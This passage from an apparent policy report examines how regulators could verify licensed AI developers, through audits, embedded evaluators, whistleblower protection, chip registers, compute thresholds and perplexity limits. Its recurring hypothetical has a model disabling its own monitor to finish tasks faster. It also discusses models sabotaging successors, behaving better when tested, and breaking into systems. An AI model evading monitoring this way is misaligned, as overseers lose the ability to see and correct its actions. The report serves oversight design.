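A licence would change the incentives that produced this record. Google had no evident legal duty to publish its incidents, so its silence doesn't show that it would defy a clear order to report them. Legal duties seem to affect developers' behaviour. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including xAI, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, although it judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth".

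A licence could also make developers less open. Anthropic risked embarrassment when it published its four incidents. If it had also risked losing permission to build its next model, its managers might have searched less thoroughly for problems or waited for legal advice before publishing. An authority could reduce this temptation by punishing concealment much more heavily than promptly reported incidents.

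The record is least useful for predicting how developers will behave with much more dangerous models. The test incidents did limited damage, and no developer has had to give up a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars because of a risk that its rivals were ignoring. The closest evidence, the retreat from promises to pause, isn't encouraging. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that it will make some sacrifice, but not whether it would accept a year's delay.

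Larkfield AI, the invented applicant, made no promises in 2023. It has reported no incidents, perhaps because it has hardly tested its models for hacking. The authority could get a list of problems from the contractors that tested Larkfield's models, then ask Larkfield to search its logs and report what it finds. If Larkfield left out an incident on the contractors' list, the authority would have a reason to investigate before granting a licence.

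## How can outsiders check what a permitted developer does?

Outsiders can read a developer's documents, test its models, audit it, work inside it, or hear from its employees. They learn little from documents and tests about how a developer trains its models or uses them internally. They can learn much more from audits and from evaluators working inside the developer, but in 2026 developers mostly allowed these by choice and could withdraw permission.

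Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented applicant, has a licence that requires it to monitor every AI agent working on the company's code. During training, its newest model learns that switching off the monitor lets it finish some tasks faster. No customer has access to this model. A few engineers have noticed gaps in the logs, but the work is going well and they haven't told anyone.

### Documents and interviews

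The easiest check is to read what a developer writes about its own risks and question the people who wrote it, which can expose a bad argument. In May, METR (2026), the non-profit that later examined Anthropic's test incidents, judged that an Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research. METR expected the company to revise the public version.

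A reviewer who sees private documents can also catch what a company leaves out of the public ones. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If a licence imposed extra duties once AI had doubled the pace of research, the public wording would have been accurate but quite misleading.

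The same review shows how much an outsider can learn from documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could reach these conclusions only because Anthropic gave it the evidence.

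A reviewer mostly has to assume that the developer is answering in good faith. Larkfield's risk report would describe its monitor as designed, with no hint that the model sometimes turns it off. The reviewer might learn this in an interview, but only if they happened to question one of the few engineers who knew. Larkfield's managers could prevent that by choosing who attends, perhaps without realising what they were hiding.

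### Tests of finished models

Testers can prove that a model is able to break into a network by getting it to do so. If they fail, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because they may have lacked skill or time, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests just before release come too late for some of the worst risks. While a misaligned model is still used only by the company's staff, it might sabotage its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone can't examine those. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, says that pre-release tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face because the problem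 arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is hard to dispute, though Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator.

Outside testers can also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's first search of 141,006 test runs turned up three break-ins, or about one in every 47,000 runs if each incident took a single run. An outsider who ran 1,000 tests of a model that misbehaved at that rate would have only about a 2% chance of seeing it, and would need about 33,000 tests for a 50% chance.

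Outsiders can test models before release if developers let them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while it reasons). This access brought outsiders much closer to the models that matter most. But the pilot was voluntary, and a company could have withdrawn without public notice. If companies can still do this in future rounds, reassuring results might mean only that the worst performer had withdrawn.

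Testers can attack the safeguards as well as the models. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A tester doing this at Larkfield would have a reasonable chance of discovering that an agent can disable the monitor, but might not learn that one is already doing so.

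### Audits with inside access

The most detailed proposal for going further is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper whose 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that might get work from it. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor would therefore check whether Larkfield follows its own plan, and also whether that plan meets accepted practice and complies with the law.

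The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of weights or data, and harms that emerge across society, such as addiction to AI. For each risk, auditors would examine the whole company, including its hardware, its decision-making and the models used only internally. The paper argues that testing one component alone can lead to the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, Larkfield's monitor might pass every test on its own but fail in the one place where the new model runs.

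The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What auditors examine | How far they rely on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavily | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
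| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, in enough depth to rule out significant deception | Hardly at all | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access at higher levels. It can include a model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. The allocation of computing power may be the most useful to a licensing authority, since a large block of chips with no recorded purpose could be in use for an undeclared training run. Companies will worry about leaks, so the paper suggests showing some secrets to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests letting AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That would need care, because if the developer's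 own model wrote the summary, the auditors would be relying on the system they were auditing.

Practice in January fell well short of this. Most outside assessments used only public information and products. Developers that gave assessors more access did so under private contracts, and they could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published. The paper describes AAL-2 as a near-term goal, but says that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need new technology and new ways of organising audits.

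A licensing authority therefore cannot yet get an audit that rules out deception by a determined developer. The authority should still require AAL-2, because a licence depends on how the company behaves between releases, and an AAL-1 audit provides too little information about the company.

Audits also go out of date. The paper warns that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that each one state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they stop being true. It would combine periodic reviews of governance with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, and add extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. If auditors had visited Larkfield a month before the new model started work, they would have correctly reported that the monitor recorded everything. Under the paper's rules, that conclusion would lapse once Larkfield put a different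 model behind the monitor, and someone would have to check again.

### Who licenses and pays the auditors

A government could provide enough auditors by licensing private bodies to do the work, as the House of Representatives' bill would with its independent verification organisations (IVOs). Private bodies can hire specialists faster than a ministry can, and several of them can try different methods. The government would have to judge a handful of IVOs instead of every test they run.

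If developers pick and pay their own IVOs, as companies do with financial auditors, they can shop for the most lenient one. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The paper also proposes requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts, and wait before moving between auditing and industry.

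The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The most promising is probably for developers to pay into a common fund as a condition of their licences, and for the authority to assign the auditors. The industry would still bear the cost, but Larkfield couldn't reward a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. An IVO might still go easy on all developers if it thought its own licence depended on friendly politicians, so the rules for renewing that licence matter as much as the fees.

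### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company continuously instead of visiting as auditors do. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. In the passage quoted in full in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), these evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it whatever its rivals did.

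Unlike auditors, embedded evaluators can see a problem before anyone has written it down. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and speak directly to employees. At Larkfield, an evaluator who ate lunch with the engineers might hear about the gaps in the logs within a week.

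Anthropic's first partner, announced on 18 September, was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. In October it said it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had attacked in July.

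Anthropic says evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR meets that standard much more convincingly than Accenture. Accenture makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, and a harsh report on a leading developer could make those businesses hesitate. Its work can still be useful, but an authority should give its favourable findings less weight.

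METR began working inside Anthropic in August to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the study used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR could not have estimated this as well from public models, because the best evidence concerned models that Anthropic hadn't released.

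Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a good reason, particularly for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of METR's embedded team. But the public has to trust METR's account of how it reached its conclusions.

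A licensing authority could solve much of this problem by reading the unredacted report. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests this for some regulators, with a shorter version for everyone else. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena might work once, but a standing duty to give the authority a full copy would be better because no official would have to start a political fight to see it.

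OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements it signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities there. Outsiders rarely get to examine training itself. Goodfire will act more as a contractor than as an outside check, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

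Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The terms support his argument. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. So if a Larkfield engineer told an evaluator about the logs under similar terms, the public might learn only that the company had declined to confirm an unspecified claim. The evaluator would do better to find the gaps in the logs itself and report those.

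Giving evaluators access isn't enough if nobody acts on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on real decisions. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute in public. That would suit a licensing regime, since each claim could be a condition of the licence.

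### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and chief executives signed for the other companies.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

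1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into systems it shouldn't.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

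Including training is important because a company could otherwise satisfy the accord with tests just before release. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation. That is a generous reading of the third layer, which asks for an outsider's assessment but not, in Mascellino's account, for the access an employee has. A weak common standard can give companies an excuse to retreat from a better one. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

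The accord creates no legal duties. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding but told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory that dismissed its external auditor would face real embarrassment, but nobody could order it to hire another.

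### Pay, the revolving door and revocable access

Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and threatens heavy fines. Without such enforcement, Karpf expects embedded evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

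Karpf argues that evaluators will end up captured or outmatched whether or not they are paid as well as the company's own staff. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and says that the best engineers attract offers of eight or nine figures. If evaluators earn similar salaries, Karpf reasons, the money will come from people deeply invested in the company being checked. If they earn a fifth as much as the staff they sit beside for similar work, they will eventually apply for a job at the company.

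METR has a partial answer to this. It is funded by donations, has accepted no money from AI companies and doesn't take donations from employees of frontier ones. In August it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That should pay for good salaries, though not the ones Karpf describes. But METR uses significant amounts of free access to companies' models, which it would have to replace if it fell out with them. Donations can support one organisation of this size, but they probably can't pay for permanent teams inside every licensed developer.

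Donations also don't stop evaluators from hoping for a job at the developers they evaluate. A cooling-off period would help, but it would make recruitment harder. The claim that evaluators will be outmatched looks too strong, because finding a flaw is often easier than building a system without one. METR found new holes in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI with one or two people in three weeks.

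Gyges (2026), whom Karpf cites, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify some METR staff from auditing Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. But most of the people who understand frontier models come from the same small community, so a strict rule could leave hardly anyone to do the work. Disclosing such ties and keeping the people with the strongest conflicts off each team seems a reasonable compromise until there are more evaluators.

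METR's published findings are some evidence that it can resist this pressure. It reported that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold and that Anthropic had hidden most of the best evidence. But readers can't see how a friendlier evaluator's choices about what to pursue would have differed from METR's.

Gyges's last objection is the strongest, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Donations, disclosure and good character don't change this. An evaluator who knows that one harsh report could end the arrangement has a reason to soften its findings, and might do so honourably, believing that some access is better than none. Amodei's November essay included embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation, so Amodei seems to accept the need for compulsion.

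### Inspectors with the law behind them

American nuclear plants are legally required to give government inspectors access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at most sites with operating reactors. Under its regulations, the plant must give them office space and immediate access equivalent to an employee's, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors must move to another site after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The plant's owner can't dismiss them, and the NRC can fine the plant or order it to shut down.

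Federal bank examiners have similar powers. The law lets them look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and large banks have teams of examiners on site most of the time. Senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. Banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, so industry funding need not compromise supervision as long as no bank can withhold the money.

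| Outsiders | What gives them access | What they can publish | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's consent | Conclusions, after redactions | Publicity |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | A four-month agreement | Two reports, after redactions; staff interviews only with confirmation | Publicity |
| NRC resident inspectors | Federal regulations | Most inspection reports | Fines or an order to shut down |
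| Federal bank examiners | Federal law | Very little, since their findings are confidential | Orders, fines or removal of managers |

The evaluation group METR can tell the public more about Anthropic than a bank examiner can about a bank. Secrecy makes banks more candid with examiners, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing when supervisors have been too lenient. An AI authority should give embedded evaluators the powers of a bank examiner and let them publish their conclusions, as METR can.

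Legal authority doesn't guarantee that inspectors will see a problem or act on it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses, and 31 of their warnings were unresolved. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't pushed hard enough for the bank to fix its problems.

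Frontier AI would be harder to inspect than either. A reactor changes slowly and works on known principles, while a developer may have a new model every few months, which even the people who trained it would understand only a little better than the inspectors. Still, the difference in legal standing is easy to fix. A licence could bar the developer from training a frontier system unless evaluators chosen by the authority are in place. If Larkfield then locked them out, it would lose its permission to build, not just its reputation for openness.

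### Protecting whistleblowers

An employee who reports wrongdoing can reveal that managers knew about a problem and decided to ignore it, which no document or test would show. Employees also work on the training runs and internal models that outsiders rarely see. But a report usually covers only the part of the company where one person works, and it may be mistaken or motivated by a grudge. It is best used to decide where auditors or inspectors should look, so that they can establish the facts.

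Employees won't report much if doing so could ruin them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger to the public, and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

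That protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Larkfield engineers write ordinary code, so they might not qualify. Californian law also protects employees in general when they report lawbreaking, but dangerous conduct at an AI company is often legal. Licensing would narrow this gap. If monitoring were a condition of Larkfield's licence, switching it off would be a breach that any employee could report. The authority should extend the same protection to contractors, including embedded evaluators, and void any agreement that stops them from talking to it.

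Whistleblowing may become less useful as AI does more of the work. A company that once needed 50 engineers to train a model may need only five, and it is easier to pick five loyal people and pay them to stay silent. An AI agent might report its employer, but few companies would want an agent that did, and an authority could hardly rely on such reports.

For now, Larkfield's engineers know more about the gaps in the logs than any outsider. If one of them told the authority which week to look at, an inspector could ask for that week's logs and compare them with the record of when the chips were running.

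## How could building without permission be detected?

Auditors and embedded evaluators can watch only the developers that let them in, and a barred developer would not let them in. To detect its work, a government needs evidence that the developer can't avoid leaving. The best candidate is hardware, because training a frontier model keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months.

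The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that chips are easier to police than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Examining the models instead would not work yet, because current techniques cannot reliably show an outsider what is happening inside them.

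### How long a training run takes

Nvidia's H100 chip sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 289 days on 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost around $310 million. At 700 watts each, they would draw 7 megawatts before cooling, as much as several thousand homes.

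| Training run | Chip-hours | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 0.69 million | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 6.9 million | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 operations | 69 million | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

A run of 10^26 operations would be hard to hide from a government that was looking for it, but a run of 10^24 needs only about $3 million worth of chips and enough time. The times in the table are also on the long side. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, which implies around 10^15 operations a second from each chip. That speed is possible with less precise arithmetic and would cut every time in the table by 60%.

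### Registering chips and finding the rest

The simplest system would rely on the companies that rent out chips. In a model the UN board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would check that notification before granting access. Banks already make similar checks on customers' identities to prevent money laundering. The board considers the model technically feasible and says it could support a licensing system. But it would miss a developer that rented chips in a country outside the system or used its own data centre.

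MIRI's draft agreement assumes that rivals will try to cheat. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the draft's cap of 10^24 operations. Governments would track new chips from the factory, which is fairly easy because there are so few manufacturers. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

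Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, since some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They also think old chips will still matter after new ones outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If a hypothetical country registered 99.9% of its ten million chips, the other 10,000 could still perform 10^26 operations in 289 days.

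A national licensing authority would find it easier than a treaty body to detect unlicensed development, at least by domestic companies, whose landlords, electricity suppliers and employees might reveal it. The authority could also require chip sellers and data centres to report to a register. It would be much less likely to find a foreign government's secret project.

A register would also help catch exempted developers that exceed their terms. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented applicant, rents 12,000 chips for a year, which gives it 105 million chip-hours. Its licensed run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations accounts for 76 million. Larkfield could use the remaining 29 million to serve many customers, or to train an undeclared second model with about 4 × 10^25 operations. The register would show that these hours need explaining, but an auditor inside the company would have to find out how they were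 used.

### Checking what a cluster did

An inspector must first determine whether a cluster is training a new model or running an existing one. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while serving customers can be split into smaller, separate jobs. But reinforcement learning looks a lot like serving customers, because the model spends much of that training phase producing attempts at tasks. As developers use more reinforcement learning, traffic between chips will become a less reliable sign of training.

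The UN board suggests fitting existing hardware with power meters and network monitors that reveal tampering. These would show how hard the chips worked and how they communicated. They couldn't show what the chips had computed, a limitation that would also protect the developer's secrets.

To check how a developer trained a model, an inspector could have the developer save copies of the model during training, along with the data and code used between copies. The inspector would then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training and see whether it produced the next copy. Repeating one ten-thousandth of a run of 10^26 operations would take about 7,000 chip-hours, or less than an hour on 10,000 chips. This could expose a developer that lied about how it trained a model. It wouldn't reveal a second model the developer never mentioned, so it has to be combined with a count of the chips.

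The most ambitious idea is to build chips that can prove what they computed or block forbidden computations. Experts disagree about whether this would work between rival states. According to the UN board, optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. It would then take years for such chips to make up enough of the world's supply. Scher and colleagues add that checking chips remotely cannot replace knowing where they are, because an owner could decline to update the software. Their draft therefore starts with inspectors who have continuing physical access, and would reduce inspections as the chips improved.

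| Method | What it could show | Status in the UN board's 2025 brief, or in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers and cloud companies | Who is planning a large run | Technically feasible |
| Counting and locating chips | How much computing power exists, and where | Possible then or soon, given cooperation |
| Inspectors on site | Whether the use of chips matches what the owner declared | Possible, given access |
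| Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips | The result of an agreed test, with the model and test questions kept private | Partly usable; probably not secure against every state |
| Added power meters and network monitors | How hard chips worked and how they communicated | Proposed for existing hardware |
| Verification built into chips | Potentially any property of a computation | Research; experts disagree on feasibility |
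| Data centres that rivals build and guard together | Whether sensitive work follows agreed rules | Proposed |

Occasional visits would usually miss short training runs. Inspectors who visited a site on one random day a year would have a 79% chance of arriving during a 289-day run, but only an 8% chance of arriving during a 29-day one. The largest clusters can finish a run of 10^26 operations in a month, so they need permanent inspectors or meters. Detection also has to come early enough to stop the run, because a finished model is much easier to hide than the chips that trained it.

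Monitoring chips reveals little about research into better algorithms, which the MIRI draft would also restrict. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs would also look for unapproved methods, which would suggest forbidden research. Policing research is the most intrusive part of the scheme, and a licensing regime could hardly copy it, since the exempted developers would be improving algorithms legally.

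### When frontier models stay below the threshold

This monitoring is of limited use if the law covers the wrong training runs. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. If a law had required a licence only above 10^26 operations, Anthropic could have built most of its 2026 Claude models without one.

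Until GPT-5, each GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 operations for GPT-5 in 2025, but OpenAI broke the pattern, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains.

Larkfield's planned run is only 10% above the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, Larkfield could wait about a month and build an equally capable model without a licence. Sudden advances would be worse for the regulator. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own. A similar advance today would reduce the compute needed for a 10^26-operation model to 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

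Anthropic's disclosure also shows how little governments know about the compute behind leading models. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that leading laboratories keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. A government that metered data centres would not have had to wait for a company to volunteer the number. McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

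The disclosure doesn't make the threshold useless, because "most" leaves room for the strongest models to exceed it. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have taken more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equally strong model would now take about 10^26. A licensing threshold at that level might still cover the most capable models, but only just, and probably not for long.

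Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training takes less compute than the plan assumes, some unmonitored clusters may already be large enough. One commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan allows for, so a pause could not last as long.

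Licensing has a similar weakness. Exempted developers would keep finding ways to train models with fewer chips, and barred developers could use those methods if they leaked or appeared in papers. The exemptions would gradually undermine the monitoring they depend on. An authority could slow this by requiring licensees to keep their algorithms secret, but that would also make outside scrutiny harder.

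Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends for large developers, would offset about two years of efficiency gains if efficiency kept improving threefold annually. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the recommendation more credible. But inspectors would then have to find clusters as small as 1,000 chips. A cluster that size costs about $31 million, which many more companies can afford.

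### Spending and research compute

A licence requirement could instead depend on how much a developer spends, but a threshold for spending on a single run has much the same problem as one for compute. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and used fewer than 10^26 operations. A licensing threshold of $100 million per run would have missed it.

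Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a company's total spending on AI research as the trigger. It is harder for a company to stay below a spending limit by making one training run more efficient. But financial accounts arrive late, and an authority can't use them to find a company that nobody has heard of.

Computing power used for research may be a more useful measure than money. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. If AI multiplied research labour by ten, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast with the same compute, and ten times as fast if compute also grew tenfold. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra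 compute a company would buy to keep its more productive researchers busy, and that this favours rules limiting research compute.

The exponents are a modelling choice, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The general point is sound, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. A chip register could support such a limit, and Anthropic already proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute. The limit would apply to the company's total, so splitting the work into many small runs wouldn't avoid it.

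### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed a measure based on the model itself. He regards progress in predicting text as the key to understanding advances in AI. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity over N tokens is −(1/N) × Σ ln p, where p is the probability it gave each token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. A score of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one half.

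Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's scores for 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A developer can also measure the score during pretraining, early enough to stop.

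But scores from different developers aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, and the −ln p terms add up to 690 for each. If one model divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, they score 0.69 and 0.53. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, but developers would have to be tested on the same text, which an outside body should keep secret so that nobody could train on it.

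A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining scores but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat o3 at prediction but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 could therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry its own alignment risks.

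### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is trying to control. Anthropic proposes combining tests of a finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors. Timing is again a weakness, because these tests happen after the model has been built. Testing partway through training reduces this problem but doesn't fully solve it.

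Officials can't use capability tests or perplexity to find a barred developer, because they need access to a model before they can measure it. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but its use leaves traces outside the company, so it makes sense to use a low compute threshold to decide who must register and other measurements to decide what they may do next. Larkfield might have to register its run at 10^25 operations, then stop for tests at an agreed perplexity score and again before reinforcement learning. If the tests showed dangerous abilities, Larkfield would need a full licence to continue, even if the run never reached 10^26 operations.

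## What happened when other fields gave trusted actors special permission?

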